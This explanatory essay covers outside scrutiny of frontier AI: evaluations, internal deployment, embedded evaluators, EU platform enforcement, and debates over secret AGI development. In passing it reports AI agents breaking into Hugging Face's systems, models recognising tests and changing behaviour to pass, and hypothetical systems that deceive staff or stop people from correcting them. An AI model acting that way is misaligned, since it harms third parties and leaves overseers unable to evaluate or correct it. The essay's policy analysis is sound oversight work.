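# Transparency and public scrutiny of general-purpose AI systems that may rival human performance

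## What does transparency mean for an advanced AI system?

A general-purpose AI system is a computer system that people can use for many unrelated tasks, such as drafting a contract, fixing a program and explaining a blood test. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are examples. The term excludes software with a single function, such as spotting card fraud or recommending films. Each general-purpose product is built around a model, a very large mathematical function that turns an input into an output. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

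For an advanced AI system, transparency is the degree to which people outside the company that develops it can find out how it works, what it can do and how the company handles its dangers. Outsiders currently depend on the company for most of this information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research by more than 100 experts, lists things that developers know and others often do not: the data used in training, the safety problems that arose during development, and the results of the company's own tests.

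### How capable the systems are

Much of the interest in overseeing these systems comes from their growing abilities. By the end of 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, leading models scored over 80% on a test of graduate-level science questions, and models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. But their abilities were uneven, or "jagged", as researchers call it. Models still often did poorly at counting the objects in a picture. In software work, the best systems succeeded only half the time at tasks lasting just over two hours, and a pop-up advertisement on a website could cause a whole job to fail.

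Those figures are already old for this field. In the summer of 2026, it emerged that OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* adds that a wave of similar admissions followed, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. Firms pay skilled specialists to break into networks, usually with the owner's permission.

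Evaluators interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* worry that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour to pass. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where the models think they are unobserved.

People dispute whether today's AI systems amount to "artificial general intelligence", a phrase that usually means a machine able to match people at nearly all intellectual work. The answer depends largely on the definition. Existing systems arguably qualify if the standard is expert scores on written examinations, but their failures count against them if it is reliable performance across most paid jobs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) does not use the phrase. It counts a general-purpose system as "frontier" if its performance is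 no more than a year behind the best available, a test that a regulator could apply without settling what intelligence is. The paper also reports that many experts expect frontier systems to exceed human performance at most tasks within the coming years, though nobody can yet check this forecast.

### What outsiders cannot see

Calling AI a "black box" can express several complaints, the most familiar of which concerns the model's inner workings. A modern model contains billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, which the training process, not a programmer, sets through many small adjustments. An engineer can print out every weight and still be unable to explain why a given question produced a given answer, so developers understand this little better than anyone else. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, have built tools to help, but Bengio and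 colleagues warn that these tools need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly.

What a model can do is harder for outsiders to judge than for the developer. Nobody can tell from the weights whether a model could help someone plan a cyberattack, so people have to test it. Tests can mislead, because the questions may have leaked into the training data or the model may reach the right answer by a shortcut that fails in real use. The developer is uncertain too, but it can test internal versions that the public never gets, some with fewer safeguards.

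Transparency also covers what the company knows and decides, including what its tests found, which warnings staff raised, and why management judged a release acceptable. Disclosing this doesn't require solving a scientific problem. People at the company already know the answers or have them in documents, and the company largely chooses who else can see them.

Proposals for closer oversight mainly concern capability and company conduct, since no law can make a developer explain a model's inner workings if it does not understand them. This lack of understanding still matters indirectly, because if nobody can establish that a model is safe by inspecting it, judgments about its safety depend heavily on test results and on the company's word about them.

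### From training data to release

Developers and their contractors start work on a model by collecting text, images and code from across the internet, removing duplicates and filtering out some of the harmful material. Companies usually say little about what they gathered. They can have legitimate reasons, such as protecting intellectual property and security, though Bengio and colleagues note that silence can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed work. Silence also makes safety harder to assess, because filtering can keep a model from learning about biological threats, but outsiders cannot check a filter they cannot see.

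The next stage is **pre-training**, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text (a "token") and the training software adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. A run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so independent scientists cannot afford to repeat the work to check the company's account. Outsiders may not know that a run is under way. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, classify advance knowledge of a new run as sensitive business information that a competitor could use.

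Some developers publish details of how they train their models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes the training schedule for a family of open-source models stage by stage. The three smallest models each went through pre-training on about 22 trillion tokens, followed by four stages of "mid-training". The paper also reports that small models tend to get stuck in repetitive loops, and it describes the extra training used to counter this. Secrecy elsewhere is therefore a commercial and security decision, since nothing in the technology requires it.

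**Post-training** turns the raw model into something useful. Staff train it further on chosen examples and reward it for good outputs, such as answers that people prefer or code that passes a program's checks. They alternate training with testing until they are satisfied with the results, and save intermediate versions, or checkpoints, along the way. Until recently, external testers often saw only the last checkpoint, shortly before release, according to *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) by Apollo Research, which does such testing itself.

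**Testing**, which the field calls evaluation, means giving the model questions or staged situations and analysing its responses. Some evaluations measure skill in a dangerous field such as hacking or biology. Others check whether the model lies or takes actions that nobody requested. Many developers tie the results to a safety framework, a published policy on which risks the company measures and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. A framework states what a company intends to do, so outsiders can't tell from reading it whether the company follows it. One framework assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) promises new assessments at least every six months, but it scored zero for outside vetting of the test methods because it didn't mention any such vetting.

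Developers publish some of the results in a system card, a document that describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards and is released with it. NPR found that details of how a developer arrived at a result can be scant. External evaluators see more than the public does, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes limited access, limited information and little time as common. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release. According to a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

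**Internal deployment** is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Staff use the model to write code, produce training data, test other models and help with research on its successors. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) forecasts that companies will first use the world's most advanced AI systems internally. Anthropic has since said that it used its Mythos model widely in-house during the later stages of development. By the company's own figures, a preview version brought a fourfold average gain in staff productivity.

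Outsiders know least about an AI system when its developer is using it internally. They rarely learn how many hours a model runs without a person steering it, or what share of its changes to the training software a human expert reviews. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues want developers to report both. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that when a public product goes wrong, people notice, and the company often improves it. The public doesn't see what goes wrong in internal use, and most legal duties begin only at release. Outsiders do have a few sources of information, including the risk report, a developer's periodic assessment of the dangers posed by all its models, including unreleased ones.

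Release makes a model partly visible to outsiders. The developer first combines it with other components, such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around models such as GPT-5. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download and study them. The leading companies mostly keep theirs closed, so customers can reach the model only through the company's servers. Customers can ask it as many questions as they like, but they can't see the weights or the company's records of how other people use it. The developer also keeps updating the system, so a test from last month may describe a slightly different version from the current one.

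### Who should learn what

The public, governments and outside evaluators need different information, so decisions about who ought to have a given fact should consider each group separately instead of treating them all as "outsiders". The company's own employees also have distinct needs, and many of them know little about what other teams have found.

In 2025, several developers tested whether their models could help an untrained person make a biological weapon and could not rule it out. They released the models with additional safeguards.

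The public is entitled to know that a model may have reached a threshold in the company's safety framework, and how the company has responded. Publishing the full test transcripts would be reckless because they might contain the dangerous instructions the test was designed to detect. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers already withhold the details of their chemical and biological threat scenarios for this reason.

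Officials and biosecurity experts need more detail than the public does, and they need it sooner. Transformer's May 2025 article *We need to know what's happening with AI* argues that a finding that a model makes biological threats easier to carry out must reach them immediately, so that society can build up its defences. People who plan vaccine stocks, unlike newspaper readers, have to know which kind of threat the model makes easier.

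An outside evaluator has to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion, which it may not, and so needs to see that evidence, including the questions, the scoring rules and the model's answers. Transformer quotes an independent analyst who studied OpenAI's published biology tests for an earlier model, o1-preview, and could not tell whether the model met the company's own definition of "high risk". The analyst doubted that OpenAI could tell either.

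The employees who test an AI system, and the few colleagues who need to know the dangerous details, can tell when a published summary misstates the results. Proposals for transparency therefore often include legal whistleblower protection for employees who report violations or extreme risks.

In one such arrangement, SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and needs the company's approval to publish its findings, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The danger of the material is a good reason for that control. But the control would also let a company bury an embarrassing finding, and outside readers could not tell why it had been withheld.

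Companies also give reasons other than danger for withholding information. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power or training. The commercial reason is weaker, because a trade secret loses value with time and companies can often protect it by publishing a summary. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues suggest giving some of these facts to regulators and auditors first and to the public after a short delay. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly separates public transparency from transparency to "a carefully scoped set of actors", such as a government agency or certified auditor.

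### Who collects the evidence, and who may publish it

People outside an AI company learn about its systems in several ways. Much of the debate about oversight is over who gathers the evidence in each case and who decides whether to publish it.

| Route | Who collects the evidence | Who may publish it |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure**: information a developer gives out itself, to the public or to a regulator | The developer | The developer, which chooses the content unless a law prescribes it |
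| **External evaluation**: testing of a model by people who do not work for its developer | Outside testers, within the access and time that the developer allows | Depends on the agreement; some testers publish in full, others need the developer's approval |
| **Audit**: an outside check of a company's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public evidence | Outside auditors, from records, systems and staff interviews | The auditor or the company, usually in summary; boards and some regulators would get the full report |
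| **Embedded evaluation**: assessment by an outsider who works inside the company with access close to an employee's | The embedded evaluator | The evaluator, though the developer may require some removals |

The entry for audits follows the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, who also distinguish between evaluation and verification, which an audit combines. Measuring how well a model writes malicious code is evaluation, while confirming that a training run used as much computing power as the company claimed is verification. A tester who has only the finished model can do much of the evaluation but very little of the verification.

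Embedded evaluation is the newest of these routes, and its limits are still changing. Anthropic announced the first such partnership in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), and acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. A month later, six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Reuters reported that customer data, legally privileged documents and the model's architecture remained off limits. This arrangement fits the definition in the table fairly well.

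OpenAI's version is a borderline case. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six evaluators who will work inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". The word "towards" in the title seems to be a deliberate acknowledgement that the evaluators will not be fully embedded. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer Zvi welcomed the pilot but objected that it gives evaluators less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

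Transparency of evidence means publishing enough evidence for outsiders to check a conclusion. Even a well-placed evaluator may be unable to provide it. The usual obstacle is redaction, in which the developer asks the evaluator to remove information from its report before publication. Under the terms Zvi quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including the evidence behind a finding, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then tell readers how the redaction affects their ability to judge its conclusions.

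## Why might secrecy matter more for general-purpose AI than for consumer platforms?

Long before ChatGPT, technology companies knew more about their products than outsiders did. Facebook, now called Meta, studied its effects on users for years and published little of what it found. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a product manager who was about to leave the company, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents. She gave them to *The Wall Street Journal*, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what American companies tell investors.

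Facebook's researchers had asked teenagers about Instagram, which the company owns, and concluded in a 2019 slide that the app made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Other documents described XCheck, a programme that shielded millions of prominent users from some of the rules. The company had told its Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews its moderation decisions, that XCheck affected only a small number of decisions. Staff also warned in memos that a 2018 change to how posts were ranked, which Facebook had promoted as a way to bring friends and family closer, was rewarding outrage.

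Facebook replied that the *Journal* had misread the Instagram research. The objection had some merit, because the surveys recorded what teenagers believed the app did to them, which is weak evidence of what it did. According to the company, girls who were struggling said Instagram helped more than it hurt on 11 of the 12 problems covered. Nobody outside Facebook could check either reading, because the company held the data. In August 2021, it had disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on the platform.

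### How Europe's platform law has worked

The European Union addressed this kind of secrecy in the Digital Services Act, which the European Commission proposed before Haugen's leak and legislators adopted in 2022. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company meets its duties under the Act, including the duty to assess and reduce risks to society. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to say what it will change or to justify changing nothing.

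Article 40 lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request a platform's internal data to study risks to society. Paragraph 12 requires platforms to let qualifying researchers collect public information, such as posts and view counts, without undue delay.

Both duties started slowly. The first audit reports appeared in late 2024, and requests for internal data became possible only in October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect. The clearest test so far is the case of X, formerly Twitter, which the Commission fined €120 million on 5 December 2025. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes this as the first non-compliance decision under the Act. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* reports the Commission's findings that researchers could no longer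 access the data independently and that X's application process was full of obstacles. The fine also covered X's paid blue checkmarks, which the Commission considered deceptive, and its advertisement archive, which was hard to search.

X has since promised to screen applications faster, provide public data for free and stop using its terms of service to forbid eligible researchers from collecting it automatically. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, considered the overall plan insufficient, mainly because its audit measures were weak. The Commission accepted it anyway in July 2026, after clarifying several points (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an outside audit. X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision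 against it, arguing among other things that the Commission read Article 40(12) too broadly (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-120/26*, 2026).

The yearly audit doesn't seem to have exposed the problem. The Commission opened its investigation two years before the fine (Chan, *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros*, Associated Press), about a year before the first audits came out. If X keeps to its new deadline, researchers will get proper access to public posts a little over three years after the investigation began. Anyone with an account can read these posts, so access to a company's unreleased work would presumably be harder to win.

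### What could be different about AI

People who want closer scrutiny of AI than of platforms point to several differences between the two. A difference is one of kind if platforms have no real counterpart to the problem, and one of degree if they have the same problem on a smaller scale. For differences of degree, the remedies for platforms may only need strengthening.

A general-purpose model can contribute to a much wider range of harms than a social network can. The same model may draft a fraudulent email, find a flaw in a hospital's software and answer a question about growing viruses. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that claims of a fundamental break with every earlier technology are hard to sustain, because software that learns from feedback and copies itself has a long history. On this view, the features that deserve attention are how broadly people can reuse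 one trained model and how easily they can connect it to tools. How much the model can do also depends on the permissions its users give it. The difference from earlier technology is one of degree, but it is large, and it complicates oversight because no regulator of a single industry sees every use. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) therefore argues that the law should cover large AI developers as companies, instead of particular models or uses.

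**Harm before release** is closer to a difference in kind between general-purpose AI and consumer platforms. A feed-ranking algorithm with no users harms nobody. Facebook did test changes on some users before introducing them to everyone, but those people were already using the product. An AI agent can harm strangers while its developer is still testing it, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Other industries have long had this problem, since a chemical plant can poison a river before it has sold anything. Laws that apply only after a product is released or has a certain number of users suit social networks but don't cover this danger.

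Developers may also **not know all of their own models' capabilities**. Facebook had a similar problem, because its staff learned how the 2018 ranking change affected public debate only after making it. AI companies are also caught by surprise. Transformer cites an update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, which the company's tests failed to catch. The problem differs only in degree between platforms and AI, but it limits what a leak can achieve. Haugen could copy the Instagram findings because somebody had done the research and written it down. If nobody at an AI company has tested a model for some dangerous skill, there is no document for an employee to leak or a regulator to demand, and outsiders would need access to the model itself to test for it.

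Some **damage is hard to reverse**. A company can withdraw a faulty chatbot within hours, much as Facebook could restore an old ranking formula, but it can't recall model weights that a thief has copied or weapon instructions that someone already has. Platforms have caused irreversible harm too, including deaths in violence that users incited online, so for most harms AI differs from platforms in degree. It would differ in kind if a system actively prevented people from correcting it. Researchers take that possibility seriously but strongly disagree about it.

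AI companies use their models to write the code and run the experiments for the next ones. Social networks have no counterpart to **AI that speeds up its own development**, so this is a difference in kind, although engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades. The size of the effect is uncertain. Anthropic reports a fourfold gain in staff productivity, but even that wouldn't necessarily make its models improve four times as fast. If the effect is large, the most important changes will happen in private and leave outsiders less time to respond.

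Finally, AI could put **power in few hands**. Facebook is a precedent here too, since Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes in a company with billions of users. But even a powerful executive needs employees, and a government needs police officers and soldiers, any of whom may refuse an order. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) points out that sufficiently advanced AI could automate policing, propaganda and military work, making a coup easier. No existing system can do this, but it would be a new kind of power. Today's concentration of money and technical knowledge in AI differs from that of consumer platforms only in degree.

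Bostrom's remedy is to let people and governments around the world buy voting shares in AI companies. He estimates that ownership would then have a Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality from 0 to 1) of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, compared with 0.96 under an American government project. Shareholders would still need to know what the company had built in order to use their votes well. His illustrative scheme also allows founders' shares with a thousand votes each, which could give founders the kind of control Zuckerberg has over Meta.

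Restricting access to advanced AI can concentrate power, as secrecy can. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) shares the worry about a small group of unelected people in control, so it opposes safety measures that limit advanced AI to a select few. Disclosure has an advantage over such measures because it can inform outsiders without restricting who may use the technology.

### Kokotajlo's argument against building AGI in secret

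Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made the best-known case against secret development in April 2025. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as good as the best human specialists at every cognitive task. His argument has six premises:

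1. There is a good chance that a company will train such a system before 2030.
2. The company will keep it secret for months while using it to build still more powerful ones. Its leaders will fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a government shutdown. Kokotajlo guessed that three to nine months already passed between the first appearance of a leading capability and its announcement.
3. Only a few dozen people will then be responsible for working out whether the system can be trusted. An equally small group of executives and White House officials will decide which of their warnings to act on.
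4. Hurried and largely automated development will produce at least a few faults that lead the system to stop people from noticing and fixing them. Once the system is more capable than its overseers and has wide access, one such fault could be catastrophic.
5. A group this small, with reasons to believe that all is well, will probably miss the fault.
6. Even if the system works exactly as intended, those who control it will have unprecedented power over everyone else, and good people will be tempted to abuse it.

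He concludes that secrecy is unsafe because of the third, fourth and fifth premises, and unethical because of the sixth. His odds for the outcomes are only a rough sketch. They add up to 95%, and two of the categories he gives odds for are not on his list.

Kokotajlo used to think that openness would intensify the race between developers and that whoever cut the most corners would win. He now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces, and that China will find out about secret work anyway. He cites the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, which hid its work from Congress but not from Soviet spies. Bostrom adds that Harry Truman learned of the project only after he became president.

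Kokotajlo wants openness with limits. The public would know what the newest systems can do, and at least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to the models a company uses internally, but terrorists would not get the weights. He accepts that some bad actors would learn things sooner. In return, he expects ten to a thousand times more brainpower to go into checking the company's safety arguments.

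The argument's assumption that the danger would shrink if more people knew is weaker than the forecast in its first premise, which most critics attack. Kokotajlo concedes that "the same tiny group of biased people" would still make the decisions. A commenter on the forum version of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* goes further and argues that telling the public would change little, because power belongs to whoever chooses the system's goals. In the commenter's view, no existing process could turn the wishes of millions of people into those goals, and the government would probably take control of any attempt to create one.

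Haugen's leak partly tests this assumption. Two weeks after the first *Journal* articles, Facebook paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children. The plan was still pending, and publicity made it embarrassing to continue. Established practices, such as how the company ranks posts, proved much harder to change. Publicity may therefore do more good before an AI company switches on a risky system than afterwards, which supports Kokotajlo's demand for early notice. The leak doesn't support his hope that outsiders would find a hidden fault. If a system can deceive staff who have its weights and training records, even a large number of researchers who can only send it questions may do no better.

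The second premise is also less accurate now. METR's evaluators are inside Anthropic, so one leading developer is less closed than Kokotajlo expected. But they are there at Anthropic's invitation, which the company could withdraw when the stakes are highest.

### Can the public debate what it cannot see?

Kokotajlo had already made a more modest argument in 2024 with Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI at the White House. They had disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed that September, but they wrote in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) that they were both deeply uncertain about what AI would become. Some forecasters expected it to matter about as much as word processing, and others expected machines more capable than people.

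Ball and Kokotajlo point out that each leading developer says society should decide AI policy democratically, but the most advanced research takes place inside those companies, which rarely publish it. Citizens and even many experts don't know what the companies are building, so they cannot deliberate about it. Legislators may then pass harmful laws out of ignorance, or do nothing when they should act. In the worst case, only a few executives and senior officials would know that a world-changing system existed, which Ball and Kokotajlo consider incompatible with republican government.

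They propose four measures:

- Developers would announce when a model first reaches a major new capability, without revealing how they achieved it. A government institute could pass on the news without naming the company.
- They would publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow.
- They would publish their reasons for believing that a model will not cause a catastrophe, with sensitive details removed. No regulator would have to approve these documents.
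- Whistleblowers at AI companies would have legal protection.

The weakest premise is that deliberation is "simply impossible" without this information. Legislatures regularly debate military and intelligence matters that most members know little about, usually by giving a small committee the secret details. Californians also argued about SB 1047 for months. Better information would not necessarily settle such arguments, since Ball and Kokotajlo knew far more than most voters and still disagreed about the bill.

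People can debate general principles without inside knowledge, but if they don't know that an unreleased model exists, they can't judge whether a company should let it work unsupervised or whether a proposed law addresses a real problem. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* similarly says that published safety practices could help policymakers decide whether further regulation is justified. The company has an interest in that decision, since it presents disclosure as a way to preserve "private sector agility", but the reasoning doesn't depend on its motives.

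### How quickly a report goes out of date

Late information is less useful when the subject is changing quickly. Evaluators often measure an AI system by the length of task it can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every four months, a report on a company's best system as of six months ago is one and a half doublings out of date, and the company's current best system can handle tasks about 2.8 (2^1.5) times as long. A reported length of four hours would now be more than eleven.

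The size of the gap depends on both the delay and the pace:

| Age of the report | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times behind | 1.3 times behind |
| 6 months | 2.8 times behind | 1.8 times behind |
| 9 months | 4.8 times behind | 2.4 times behind |

The calculation assumes that growth is steady, that the report covered the best system the company had at the time, and that its newest internal system is on the same trend. But progress comes in jumps with each new model, so a six-month-old report may be current or badly out of date. The result also doesn't mean that the new system is 2.8 times as dangerous, because task length mostly measures skill at software work, and a small improvement can matter more than a large one if it makes a model capable enough for an amateur to use in attacking a power grid.

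Platforms change too, but a six-month-old study of how Instagram affects teenagers would probably still be worth reading. Enforcement as slow as in the X case would work even less well for AI. At the faster pace, three years contain nine doublings, or growth of about 500 times. That trend may not last three years, but even if it doesn't, the regulator would almost certainly be ruling on a system the company had already replaced.

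For this reason, some proposals tie disclosure to events instead of a fixed schedule. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, told Transformer that companies should inform the public closer to when they notice a new capability. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a later document from a project Kokotajlo presents, treats delay as a design choice. Planners have to decide who learns of a training run or experiment, and how soon.

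### The case that AI is a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise that AI needs exceptional treatment. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in charge. The title has caused some confusion, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they explain that they never meant to trivialise the work of adapting to AI.

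"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of AI methods from the building of useful products and from people's adoption of those products. It argues that benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so a sudden advance in a laboratory has little direct effect on the world. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work. American factories had electric power for nearly 40 years before it clearly raised measured productivity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are two years old, but the difference between trying a tool and relying on it still matters.

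Caution slows adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave away the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor expect buyers to demand proof of reliability in minor tasks before trusting AI with major ones, so a system that misreads its instructions would fail long before it controlled anything important.

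The same reasoning leads them to look for protection outside the model. A persuasive email can be harmless or criminal depending on who sends it and why, and a model often can't tell which. Email filters and better-secured networks can stop an attack regardless of who wrote the message. They call catastrophic loss of control a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that further research could show whether it is.

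Social media strengthens Narayanan and Kapoor's case, because it did wide harm with fairly simple AI. In 2018 the head of a United Nations fact-finding mission said that social media had played a "determining" role in the violence against Myanmar's Rohingya minority. The system involved had no superhuman ability and had long been on the market. When a car crashes, investigators can usually trace the cause, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that blame for social media's harms is much harder to assign and that the research is still contested. They expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. If they are right, the most important hidden facts are about how people use AI products and what goes wrong, much as they were at Facebook.

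In reply, *AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Those effects could still speed up later, and the history of electricity can't rule that out.

A stronger reply is that AI companies use their own models. Most of the obstacles to adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe arise among customers, such as hospitals that want evidence and factories that need rebuilding. A developer that gives a new model to its own programmers needs no outside buyer's approval and has staff who are eager to use it. Adoption could therefore be fastest inside AI companies, where the public sees the least of it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider whether AI might speed up AI research, but they expect automation to keep increasing gradually. The break-in at Hugging Face also shows that a system can do harm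 before any customer has tested its reliability, although human investigators dealt with the incident and it was far from a catastrophe.

If models behave better when they recognise a test, that also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that unreliable systems will fail early. They regard such deception as an engineering problem and note that better AI also helps people detect it. They may be right, but outsiders can judge whether detection is keeping up only if developers publish the results.

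Both sides favor more transparency. Narayanan and Kapoor call it "unconditionally helpful" for reducing risk, and they support incident reporting and whistleblower protection as policies that make sense whatever AI becomes. Their disagreement with Kokotajlo affects what companies should disclose first. He wants the public to learn early what unreleased models can do, while they put more weight on how people use AI in practice and how it fails. A developer could fully meet one demand while telling the public almost nothing about the other.

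## What do AI companies publish now?

Little of what AI companies publish would satisfy either Kokotajlo or his critics. The most detailed survey of what they publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard that researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have worked on since 2023. A foundation model is a large model that developers can build many products on, so the index covers companies that make image generators as well as those that make general-purpose chatbots. Kapoor is one of the index's authors, and Narayanan sits on its advisory board.

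### How the transparency index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies by how many of its 100 yes-or-no indicators they meet. Of these, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, such as data, labour and electricity. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its tests and safeguards, and 36 cover what happens after release. The index includes notes on what counts as an answer. For example, a company has to name its five largest sources to get the point for licensed data.

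For Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), researchers asked each company for a report on its flagship model, scored the report, and gave the company a chance to clarify its practices or disclose more. They contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of those wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six, including Anthropic's, from public material, using an AI agent to help them search. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report was 30%, down from 74% a year earlier. Companies that took part more actively scored considerably higher, so a low score may partly reflect reluctance to take part.

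The first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, used only information already public, and companies scored an average of 37 out of 100. For the second, in May 2024, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and the average rose to 58. Each developer released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Several revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used in training, and others said they did not pay people to create training data. Companies had evidently withheld some facts only because nobody had pressed them.

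The average score in the December 2025 edition was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Amazon scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from a very good one.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reported these results, but the fall from 58 to 40 exaggerates the decline. The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025, requiring more detail for some points and adding new subjects. They also graded a different set of companies. Four new companies (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) scored between 14 and 32, and without them the 2025 average would have been about 49.

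Some of the decline reflects companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Tougher questions also can't easily explain the results for Meta and Mistral, since Amazon, Anthropic and Google answered the same questions and lost six points or fewer.

Companies reveal least about their training data, the computing power they use, how people use their models and what effects the models have. Narayanan and Kapoor care most about the last two. Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. Companies publish more about tests, though seldom enough for an outsider to repeat them. No company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the test questions, so readers can't tell whether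 a high score reflects ability or memorized answers.

The index measures whether a company publishes information, not whether the information is true or the company behaves well. A developer could describe a reckless release policy in full and still earn the points. Every indicator counts equally, so disclosing the water used in training earns as much as disclosing an evaluation of the model's risks. The researchers score a flagship product, so they learn little about the unreleased models that worry Kokotajlo.

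### How reviewers grade safety

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, assesses companies' conduct as well as their disclosure. For the July edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents and a company survey. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, covering 37 indicators. The experts could weigh the indicators as they saw fit, and the published grade is an average.

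The Future of Life Institute gave these grades overall and in three of the areas:

| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | B- | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | C+ | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D | F | F |
| xAI | F | D | D- | F |
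| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F | D- | F | F |

"Existential safety" means a company's preparations for AI that could escape human control. Every company's grade for sharing information is at least as high as its overall grade, and most are higher, so if the reviewers are right, the leading developers are better at describing their safety work than at doing enough of it.

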